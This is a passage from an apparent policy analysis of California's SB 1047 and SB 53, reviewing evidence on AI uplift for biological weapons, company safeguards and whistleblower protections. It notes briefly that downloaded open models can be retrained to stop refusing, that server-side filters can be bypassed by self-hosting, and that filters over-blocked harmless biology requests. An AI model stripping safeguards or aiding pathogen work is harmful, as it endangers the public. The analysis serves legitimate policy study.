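
Wiener replied that AI developers themselves took the danger seriously. OpenAI and Anthropic had identified CBRN capabilities as a potential threat from their models. Wiener also cited Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, who expected that AI would soon be able to create novel pathogens. The legislature was considering separate bills on deepfakes and discrimination because it normally took up such proposals one at a time.

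Judging by the January trials, Lofgren was right about the models of 2024. But the bill was about models that did not exist yet, and evidence of past attacks could not establish what those models would be able to do. Testing would have produced better evidence, so the case for requiring tests was stronger than the case for the ban on release. The ban depended on a company, and perhaps a court, correctly interpreting the results of an immature test.

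### Who answers for someone else's misuse

Even people who accepted the danger disagreed about who should prevent it. NetChoice and its allies argued that the law should punish whoever misuses a model, and Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that making a biological weapon was already a federal crime. But a criminal trial comes after the attack, and the threat of a sentence may not deter someone planning mass murder. A developer can find out what its model makes possible before an attack.

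Eight House Democrats from California argued the opposite in a letter to Newsom on August 15. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes them calling it unreasonable "to expect developers to completely control what end users do with their products". Mark Surman, president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Roll Call that a developer could run all the proper safety tests and still be liable when someone else modified the model. He argued that this would make anyone who created anything responsible for all the innovation that followed.

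The concern was greatest for open models, which anyone can download and change. Gandhi's *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply from Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, to the House members, noted that responsibility would pass to anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning. If a stranger spent $50,000 fine-tuning an open model to remove its refusals and then used it to plan a biological attack, the original developer would therefore still be responsible for the model.

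The developer would have been liable for the attack only if the attorney general showed that it had broken one of its duties, for example by failing to take reasonable care over the modifications others might make. As Bengio and colleagues stressed, the bill did not impose strict liability, meaning liability without fault. Surman's description therefore went too far, though a developer could still worry that a court, looking back after a disaster, would find almost any precaution inadequate.

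Open models also posed a problem that careful drafting could not remove, because a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. If an open model had dangerous biological abilities, reasonable care might well mean not publishing it. *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047*, hosted by the R Street Institute, predicted that open-source AI near the frontier would gradually be phased out. Lofgren expected developers to stop releasing open models and small companies to lose access to technology they could not afford to build.

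The extent of these effects would have depended on what the tests found. A company could still have published a powerful model that could not materially help with a critical harm. But the bill would have stopped the release of an open model that gave novices serious help with a pathogen, unless the developer found a safeguard that users could not remove. This restriction was a real drawback, though supporters could fairly answer that it was the purpose of the bill.

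### Sacramento or Washington

OpenAI's main objection was that the federal government should act instead of California. In a letter to Wiener on August 21, OpenAI (2024) argued that CBRN risks were a matter of national security, best left to federal agencies with the right expertise. It warned that if states competed for the few specialists, everyone's policy would be worse. It cited Biden's executive order, voluntary commitments to the White House and bills in Congress as signs that the federal government was already acting.

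Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat in the House, also argued that a California law would do little, because someone could publish an open model in another state and Californians could download it (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They wanted federal rules on the physical tools needed to make CBRN weapons. Wiener responded to fears that companies would leave by saying that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. Andreessen Horowitz disputed this, since the text didn't mention doing business in the state. Few companies able to spend $100 million on a model would want to stop doing business in California, but a foreign developer with no business there could have ignored the law.

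Supporters agreed that federal law would be better but did not expect any. Wiener wrote that, apart from a ban on TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology law since computers used floppy disks. Saunders and Kokotajlo added that the federal efforts OpenAI cited did nothing to protect whistleblowers, and that Congress could override California whenever it chose. Under the bill, federal law prevailed wherever the two conflicted. President Trump revoked the executive order five months after OpenAI cited it, which weakened the company's argument.

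Others worried about the state's economy. Meta told Wiener that the bill would make California unfavorable to AI development, according to a Reuters story carried by ThePrint. Nancy Pelosi, a former House speaker from San Francisco, called the bill "as well-intentioned as it is ill-informed" in an interview with KQED. Wiener replied that people had made similar predictions about the state's data privacy law and that California had remained the center of the industry.

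### The part that opponents left alone

These objections concerned the duties on developers. The letters from OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and the NetChoice coalition did not mention the whistleblower section. This doesn't mean they supported it, and OpenAI had an obvious reason to avoid the subject that summer. But Lofgren told Wiener directly that she supported the whistleblower provisions, and repeated this with Eshoo, citing recent reports that OpenAI had barred staff from airing safety risks.

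The members of Congress nevertheless asked Newsom to veto the whole bill, and he did. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that lobbies on AI policy, then wrote to the members asking them to pass whistleblower protections in Congress (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*).

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom (2024) did not discuss whistleblowers in his September 29 veto message either. He objected that the bill judged models by their cost and computing power, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a system was used and imposed strict standards on even a large model's most basic functions. He called for rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

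The first objection has some force for biological weapons, because the bill's safety duties did not cover design tools. But that is a reason to cover more models, which most opponents would have liked even less. The second objection applies poorly to biological risk, because a general-purpose chatbot that helps students with homework may also be able to help someone work with a pathogen. The danger comes from that ability, whatever the company sells the product for. In a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

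Newsom rejected OpenAI's main argument in his veto message. He disagreed that California had no role in national security risks from AI, and wrote that a California-only approach might well be justified, especially if Congress did nothing. He also agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe and that developers must adopt safety protocols. This left room for a bill that asked companies to publish their protocols and protected employees who reported dangers, without letting the state block a release.

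Newsom promised to work with the legislature and outside experts on a new approach. According to Anthropic (2025), he assembled a working group of academics and industry experts to recommend one. In 2025, the group reported growing evidence that AI models add to the risk of novices making CBRN weapons, in a passage quoted by Senator Scott Wiener's office. By then Wiener had a narrower bill, SB 53, before the legislature.

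## 2025 and 2026: tests of how much AI helps with biological weapons

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, the published trials had assessed only written plans and answers, and had found no clear benefit from chatbots. Over the next two years, researchers compared newer models with practicing virologists and gave 153 novices access to a laboratory for eight weeks. AI companies also tested their own models and restricted some of them. The results seem to contradict each other, mainly because the tests measured different things.

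### Models against virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, poses the kind of problem a virologist might take to a colleague when an experiment fails. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI models across the sciences, reports that the test has 322 questions and uses both text and images. Virologists with internet access scored 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, scored 43.8 percent and did better than 94 percent of the virologists.

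The virologists' low score partly reflects the format. Each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and the test-taker must identify all the true ones (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). Someone who guesses on a question with four statements will be right about one time in 16. But the models faced the same rule, so the format does not explain o3's lead.

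This result mattered because troubleshooting is practical advice, and the experts did worse than the AI even though they could use the internet. That weakened the argument skeptics could make in 2024, that chatbots mostly repeated what was already online.

The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges. Companies also run different versions of it. Beam's developer skipped every question that needs an image, so the model's score is not comparable with o3's.

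### Novices at a computer and in a laboratory

A beginner may not know what to ask a model, or may not notice when the answer is wrong. To measure uplift, researchers therefore have to test people who are using the model, not just the model itself.

Zhang and colleagues compared performance with AI and with the internet alone on eight sets of biology tasks done on a computer. Ten people without a science background took the written and multiple-choice tests, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, worked on longer tasks under one condition or the other. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

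The comparison with experts is uneven because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Ten people is also a small group, and some participants had experience in testing language models. But the gap between novices with and without AI is too wide to explain by chance. Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models' capabilities.

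Participants in that study did no laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial so far. Active Site, a research organization in Massachusetts, ran it from June to August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety filters were off.

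The participants attended 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but they worked with a type of virus that does not cause disease. They received safety training and four hours of instruction in using AI, but nobody taught them laboratory methods or told them which materials to choose. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

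| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.76 |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% | 0.06 |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% | 0.025 |

The first row shows the main result, which the researchers had chosen in advance. It rests on very few people, since only five of 76 finished without AI and four of 77 with it. Two more finishers in the AI group would have put that group ahead. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they got, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

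The AI group did better on more sensitive measures. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and its members who grew cells successfully did so about six days sooner on average. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than a planned result. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the trial gives some assurance that there was no large effect, along with signs of a modest one, which seems right for the novices and models tested.

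Both studies used models from the same period, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better models do not explain why novices gained so much at a computer and so little in the laboratory. The likelier reason is that novices in the laboratory study had to carry out the physical work after getting a correct answer, while those in the computer study only had to give the answer.

### Companies act before the laboratory results

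Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their safeguards before anyone had the laboratory results. IntuitionLabs reports that Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which requires stronger protection against misuse and theft of the model, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic had been unable to rule out that Opus 4 gave the kind of help that calls for this level, according to a summary of the model's *System card*, a company report on its tests. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's own trials had found a notable benefit to novices planning to acquire biological weapons, and that earlier trials of this type were very small, some with 8 to 10 participants.

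OpenAI made a similar decision that July. It treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and use other tools, as "High" in biological and chemical capability. OpenAI uses that label for a model that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could give such help, and described the decision as a precaution. It took the same approach to GPT-5 in August.

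The two companies applied these restrictions because they lacked evidence of safety, whereas opponents of SB 1047 had wanted evidence of danger before the state restricted a model.

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a known weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind. The company treats its leading models as having reached CB-1, though it concedes it is hard to be sure. It says none has reached CB-2.

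### Trained users and the models of late 2026

The dispute has therefore moved toward trained people, about whom a trial of novices provides little evidence. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported results from specialists in biology, chemistry and weapons defense who had tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the model's help. They rated its contribution on a scale from 0 (no better than a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, which means that the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighboring fields. No expert gave it a 4, and one chemist gave it a 0.

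The model made serious mistakes, including quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more and figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew enough to challenge the model tended to catch these errors, while others kept them in their work. A trained person may therefore gain more from the same model than a novice, so the trial of novices may not show the upper limit of how much the model can help.

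Another exercise tested how far AI could make up for missing expertise. Five teams had 16 hours to plan a defense against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists, and three had biologists from other fields. The teams with specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others. The result is only suggestive because there were just five teams.

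Mythos 5.1 also did well on work that once required a biological design tool. When asked to predict how RNA sequences would perform and to design better ones, it roughly matched the best of 57 human participants. Anthropic treats this skill as necessary but not sufficient for designing something dangerous. The result still weakens SB 53's distinction between general-purpose models and specialized tools.

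On the Virology Capabilities Test, Mythos 5.1 scored 58 percent, Claude Mythos 5 scored 59 percent, and Claude Opus 5 scored 55 percent, so the test is no longer much help in telling which of Anthropic's recent models is the most dangerous. Anthropic now relies more on expert judgment, and the judgments are getting harder to make. When it released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it called its decision on CB-2 "much less clear" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

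In November, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Teams spent 16 hours on difficult scientific scenarios. In one, on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. Yet no team's report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but complained that nobody outside the company knew what score would have changed it. He also doubted that such exercises would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

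EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that models tested by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave better answers to biology questions but still struggled to complete a DNA design task from beginning to end. The article appeared a week after the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons.

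OpenAI's most recent high-level rating is for cybersecurity. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the company said the model was its first to reach "Critical", the level above High, in that category.

### Filters, vetted users and missing training data

The most visible safeguard is a filter, usually a separate AI model that checks requests and answers on the company's servers. When the filter flags a biology request to Claude Fable 5.1, the system can send the request to a model with weaker biological abilities, according to IntuitionLabs. Anthropic also pays people who find ways around its filters, watches for misuse and guards the model against theft.

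Filters also block legitimate research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked on Claude Fable 5 by about 85 percent, because too many of the blocked requests were harmless. The company kept its restrictions on work that could serve either medicine or weapons, such as virology and toxicology.

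Checks on users are meant to give scientists another route. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has the stronger filters. Biomedical organizations can apply to use Mythos, and Anthropic vets them first. This lets the company keep stronger filters for the public without shutting out a vaccine laboratory, but it also makes a private company the judge of who counts as a legitimate scientist.

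Evidence on how well these measures work is thin and mostly comes from the companies. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive biological information despite the safeguards. The study used models from 2025, and its participants were answering test questions rather than openly asking for a weapon. Anthropic believes its measures keep the risk of catastrophe low but not negligible.

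In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) points out that the company blocked the conversations by choice. No law had required it to. The disclosure shows that monitoring can catch some cases, but not how many it missed.

None of these safeguards prevents misuse of a model that anyone can download. The filter and the identity check run on the company's servers, so a person who runs the model on their own computers can leave them out. That person can also retrain the model to stop refusing.

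For such models, the main alternative is to remove dangerous material from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this on fairly small models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on text about biological threats and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, which an attacker might be able to find with a search engine. Removing the material also removes knowledge that legitimate researchers need, and a developer cannot restore it for vetted users as easily as it can switch off a filter on a finished model.

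### The skeptics' case

Skeptics argue that the hardest part of biology is not written down, an argument Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI makes in *Tacit Knowledge*. Delicate laboratory work depends on muscle memory and on noticing how things look and feel, which people learn from a mentor at the bench. If so, a model trained on every published biology paper would still lack what a novice most needs. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), from the University of Virginia, examines whether AI lowers this barrier at all.

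The laboratory trial supports the skeptics. Participants with AI found it less helpful in week eight than in week two. Both groups rated YouTube above any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show the correct hand movements.

Materials and equipment are a further barrier. Hong and colleagues gave their novices a fully equipped and stocked laboratory and simplified some of the tasks. An attacker would have to obtain the equipment and supplies without attracting attention, connect the steps into one process, and then produce and release a weapon. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that killed commuters with nerve gas in 1995, had money and trained scientists, but its attempted biological attacks killed no one.

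Skeptics also distrust tests that companies grade themselves. A company might play down a danger to release a product, or play it up to make the product look powerful. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Mythos 5.1 in-house. It also sets its own thresholds, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists a change to the threshold for novel weapons. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), by Stephen Turner, a data scientist who spent years in biodefense, examines how far the tests are from an estimate of real-world risk.

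### Was it the hands or the advice?

The best evidence that tacit skill may be a lower barrier than skeptics assume, at least for standard procedures, comes from the same laboratory trial. More than half of the novices managed to grow cells with only the internet, though this was expected to be hard for beginners because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye. It was also the task in which AI helped most clearly.

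Bad advice was another obstacle. RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio reviewed the trial's transcripts and notebooks to learn why so few people had succeeded at assembling DNA, and reported their findings in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026). Before starting the laboratory work, participants had to choose which pieces of DNA to combine, which they could do on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 of them (21 percent) went on to succeed, which made poor laboratory technique look like the main problem.

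But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong pieces. Their notebooks showed that only 29 people had used both the right pieces and a workable method in their final attempt. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore have been as high as 41 percent. The models had often given incorrect advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of those mistakes.

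This reanalysis weakens the claim that the trial measured a fixed limit on how much AI can help a novice, but it does not show that newer models would provide a large benefit. The 29 may have been the most capable participants anyway, and the counts cover only people who had AI, so they don't measure how much AI helps beyond what the internet provides. Repeating the trial with 2026 models would test whether newer models provide a large benefit.

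The argument about equipment is strong for a lone beginner but much weaker for someone who already works in a laboratory, like the scientists in Anthropic's five cases. Equipment may also be becoming less of a barrier. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report, that cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation are making abilities that once belonged to state programs more widely available.

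The most important evidence did not come only from companies grading their own models. Active Site registered its main outcome before the trial began and kept its assessors blind. It was not wholly separate from the industry, because one of its funders was the Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies set up and which had a representative on the advisory board. However, the funders had no authority over the design, and the published result was not favorable to the models.

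A company's finding that its model is dangerous is also fairly believable, because the resulting restrictions drive away customers. Outside checks are most needed when a company finds that its model has not crossed a threshold.

### What a legal duty to test could require

In 2024 Zoe Lofgren objected to SB 1047 partly because standard tests for critical harm did not exist. That objection is weaker now that researchers have written demanding question sets and run a large laboratory trial, and experts have a scale for rating how much a model helps. A legislature could reasonably require developers to test for biological risk.

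A law that required testing without specifying how, however, would leave too much to the developer. With models from mid-2025, a company could have reported a fourfold benefit or no significant benefit, depending on which study it chose to run. The law, or a regulator under it, would need to specify the kinds of test and the participants, who should include trained biologists as well as novices. It should require tests with the safeguards switched off, because a good filter could hide how much the model would help someone who stole it or got past the filter. It should also let outsiders examine how the tests are graded.

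Laboratory trials are too slow to run before every model release. Active Site's took eight weeks, and Anthropic and OpenAI each released a new model before it ended. The results appeared six months later. A sensible law would require quick tests of each important model, and pay for or require occasional laboratory trials to check whether the quick tests are still informative. METR (2026) published a post by one of the trial's senior authors, who had wanted to answer that question.

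Even with better tests, legislatures would still have to make a political decision about how much risk of a biological attack to accept in return for better medicine and cheaper research. Researchers cannot ethically test the whole process of carrying out an attack, and they cannot estimate how many people would attempt one by testing a model. Making each step 1.4 times as likely to succeed may add little risk if almost nobody wants to attempt an attack, but a smaller benefit could matter a great deal if a few capable groups do.

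Testing would not remove the need for whistleblowers either, because the final decision about a model still rests on judgment, and colleagues can disagree. An evaluator who thought that Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2 in June 2026 could have cited Anthropic's own doubts as grounds for a reasonable belief that the model's abilities were dangerous. SB 53's thresholds for casualties and damage would be harder to meet, because none of these tests estimates how much harm an attack would do.

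## 2025: how California's SB 53 was narrowed and what it protects

Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025, just over three months after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The March draft only protected whistleblowers at the largest AI developers and planned a public computing cluster for researchers. By the time Newsom signed the bill on September 29, it also required developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, but its whistleblower section protected far fewer people. Legislators made the deepest cuts to that section in the first week of September.

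### What the working group said about contractors

The working group that Newsom set up after the veto published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The group recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees, according to the San Francisco Public Press, which investigated SB 53's last weeks.

The group called the coverage of contractors "a central question" but did not take a side. It said that wider protection might make companies more accountable, and that it might also require developers to pay for more reporting channels and legal work.

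The group was more willing to widen what people could report. It observed that a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy may clearly create a risk without breaking any law, and suggested that legislators consider protecting reports of more than legal violations. It deliberately left out enforcement and non-disclosure agreements, although restrictive contracts had been at the center of the OpenAI affair a year earlier.

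The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, disputed the argument about cost in *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report*. It noted that the EU's Whistleblowing Directive already protects groups such as suppliers, unpaid advisers and evaluation firms, and that most of the AI companies California meant to cover already comply with it. OpenAI and Meta also had public reporting channels that they could extend to the United States.

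That is a good answer on cost. But companies had a second worry, which was what contractors might reveal to people outside the company.

### From the July draft to the September amendments

The table compares the broadest version of the bill, from July 8, with the enacted text in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The details of the July 8 version come from the summary in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

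| | July 8 draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report a danger that breaks no law | Any employee, and outside firms that assess or manage catastrophic risk, with their staff | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What they may report | Activities that pose a catastrophic risk | A "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk |
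| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Source of the harm | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Information already public | No exclusion | Excluded |
| Theft of a model that the developer must report to the state | Any theft | Theft that results in death or bodily injury |

Only the casualty threshold became easier to meet. Even that change helps less with biological weapons, because the law no longer includes the words "scheme" and "course of conduct". Someone who used a toxin in ten small attacks over a year might injure 80 people without any one attack reaching the threshold. LawAI warns that the law may not count a risk of hundreds of deaths if the deaths would occur separately.

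The change on theft also matters for biosecurity, because a thief who copies a model can use it without the developer's filters. The July draft would have required the developer to report any such theft within 15 days, but the enacted law requires a report only if someone is hurt as a result.

The July draft gave outside evaluators less protection than employees. According to the committee's summary, a developer could not use a contract to stop an evaluation firm from going to the attorney general, but the clause on outside firms did not mention retaliation. A developer could apparently have dropped a firm that spoke up.

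LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records floor amendments on September 2 and September 5. The later amendments probably removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. A California Legislature analysis of the September 2 version refers to "employees and contractors", while the analysis of the September 5 version mentions only employees. However, the wording in the September 2 analysis could be left over from July.

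The changes were large enough to send the bill back to committee. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), a transcript of the September 11 hearing, shows that the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, allowed each side two witnesses, with two minutes each. The Assembly passed the bill the next day by 59 votes to 7, and the Senate accepted the changes on September 13 by 29 to 8.

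A second analysis prepared for that hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), stated plainly that red-teamers and auditors had lost their protection. It also listed other concessions to the bill's opponents. Legislators had dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

### Who wanted fewer whistleblowers

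Nobody has publicly taken responsibility for removing contractors from the bill's protections. When the Public Press asked Wiener soon after the bill passed, he said he could not recall the details. His office declined to say which organizations had taken part. The legislature does not publish who proposes changes to a bill. The Senate Rules Committee released letters to other committees but no direct communications with Wiener.

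His staff acknowledged talking with TechNet, a trade group that represents AI companies, and receiving "technical assistance" from Anthropic, which publicly supported the bill. That doesn't show that either organization asked for this particular change.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, gave the fullest explanation. He told the Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about insiders revealing proprietary information. He argued that if the law protected too many people, many more might use it unfairly against the companies. Encode wanted to protect the public but also took the companies' concern about trade secrets seriously.

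Other early supporters criticized the narrower scope. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, a nonprofit that represents whistleblowers, called it "concerning" in an industry with so little regulation. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had backed an early draft partly for its broad protections, complained that the final law covered only certain people in certain parts of a company, and only certain threats.

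Gandhi's argument has some merit because contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. But most contractors never see a dangerous test result. SB 1047 covered contractors only if their work involved assessing or managing risk. The same limit in SB 53 would have reduced the number of contractors covered while still protecting red-teamers.

The trade-secret argument is weaker because SB 53 protects outside reports only when they go to public officials. The law exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law, and officials must "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets before passing a report to another part of government. A contractor who took the same information to a newspaper would have had no protection under the July draft either. Companies could still fear a leak from a government office, but that risk already exists under the law for reports from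 employees.

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association went further than Gandhi, objecting to any special whistleblower rule for AI even after the September amendments. In a letter quoted in the committee's September analysis, they argued that existing law protects reports of illegal acts because illegality is a clear standard. They said researchers may disagree about what is risky, so people would interpret "specific and substantial danger" differently.

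They were right that danger is harder to judge than a violation, but their two examples of existing protection do not fill the gap. Section 6310 of the Labor Code deals with unsafe working conditions, and a model that helps a stranger make a pathogen may not endanger anyone in the office. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act mainly covers corporate fraud.

The bill's sponsors had answered this objection in the spring. In a letter quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), they argued that a serious hazard in an older industry usually violates some regulation, so existing law protects the person who reports it, but that AI had few regulations to violate. The draft already let employees report dangers that broke no law, yet the committee had received no timely opposition by then.

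### Two tiers of protection

The enacted law gives one set of rights to every employee and a larger set to covered employees.

**Any employee may report a violation of law.** Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code gave employees this right before SB 53, but SB 53 gives them much more to report. A frontier developer now breaks the law if it fails to report a critical safety incident on time, or if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer must also publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests for and reduces catastrophic risks.

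The duty to follow the framework may be the most useful part of the law for whistleblowers. If a large developer's framework required approval from a safety board like the one Microsoft reportedly bypassed in India, releasing a model without that approval would violate SB 53, and any employee could report it.

SB 53 is weakened by letting developers write their own frameworks. It requires large developers to describe their thresholds for dangerous capabilities but does not set any. A company that promises only to "consider" additional safeguards is much harder to catch in a violation than one that promises to withhold a dangerous model. Developers can also change their frameworks, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

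**Only covered employees may report a danger that breaks no law.** The statute defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". According to LawAI, this could mean only the safety team, or even just the members who work on catastrophic risk. It could also include anyone who works on information security, because one type of critical safety incident is unauthorized access to a model that results in loss of property. LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to safety are probably covered, but that a court may have to decide.

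Covered employees also have an advantage when they report violations because SB 53's whistleblower provision, section 1107.1, does not repeat the trade-secret exception in section 1102.5. Section 1107.1 also forbids contracts that would stop covered employees from making a report under either section.

Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less must respect both tiers. But they do not have to publish a framework, so their employees have fewer possible violations to report.

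### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A covered employee who reports a danger must connect it to a "catastrophic risk". The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work will materially contribute to one of two outcomes:

- death or serious injury for more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to property, not counting a fall in the value of shares

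The harm must arise from a single incident in which a model gives "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon, carries out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

The statute does not define "expert-level", and test results from 2025 and 2026 could support opposing readings. An employee could cite the finding that OpenAI's o3 beat most virologists at troubleshooting experiments. A company lawyer could cite a laboratory trial that included o3, in which novices with AI were no more likely to complete the core tasks than novices without it. The wording favors the employee because it concerns the help the model gives rather than whether the user succeeds, but the user's chances of success still affect whether 50 people are at risk.

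The exclusion for public information raises a similar problem. A risk does not count if it comes from information available "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, the broad type of AI model that includes chatbots. A developer could argue that every fact in a dangerous answer appears in some scientific journal, though it could not excuse its model by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer.

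One reply, drawn from the September committee analysis, is that a search engine might help someone find material on deadly pathogens, while a frontier model can combine that material and guide the user through making a pathogen. On that view, a court should compare the whole answer with what is public rather than check each fact separately, but the statute does not settle this.

For whistleblowers, the definition of catastrophic risk covers any foundation model made by a frontier developer, including one trained with less than 10^26 operations. A specialized tool trained only on protein sequences is not a foundation model, so a covered employee who thinks such a tool is dangerous in itself cannot rely on this part of the law. The risk can still count if a chatbot operates the tool for a novice and contributes materially to the harm.

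The law also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that such activity can still be deadly, and gives the example of atomic bomb tests in Nevada.

### Whether someone must be hurt first

The Public Press reports that SB 53 protects employees only when a safety problem has already caused injury or death, or when they predict a catastrophe involving a rogue AI. Its table comparing SB 53 with other laws simply lists employees as "not protected" before harm occurs. But LawAI reads the law as protecting people who come forward before a concern turns into harm.

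The statute supports LawAI's position. Section 1107.1 protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities "pose" a danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk is by definition foreseeable. The section does not require an injury. The danger also does not have to involve a rogue AI, since the listed risks include help with a biological weapon.

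SB 53's whistleblower section uses the statute's list of "critical safety incidents" to determine who is covered, not to limit what those people may report. The term seems to cause confusion because three of the four kinds of incident on the list require actual harm. Similarly, a fire inspector is responsible for the risk of fires but can report a locked exit before a fire starts.

The newspaper's account is more accurate for other employees. They need a violation to report, and if the only possible violation is a failure to report a critical safety incident, an incident must already have happened, which in most cases means someone has been hurt.

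An employee needs reasonable cause, not proof, and the risk only has to be foreseeable and material. Rosenberg therefore overstated the burden in telling the Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. But the casualty threshold is still a serious obstacle, because an employee who is unsure whether a risk meets it may keep quiet. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, while New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person.

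### Where a report can go

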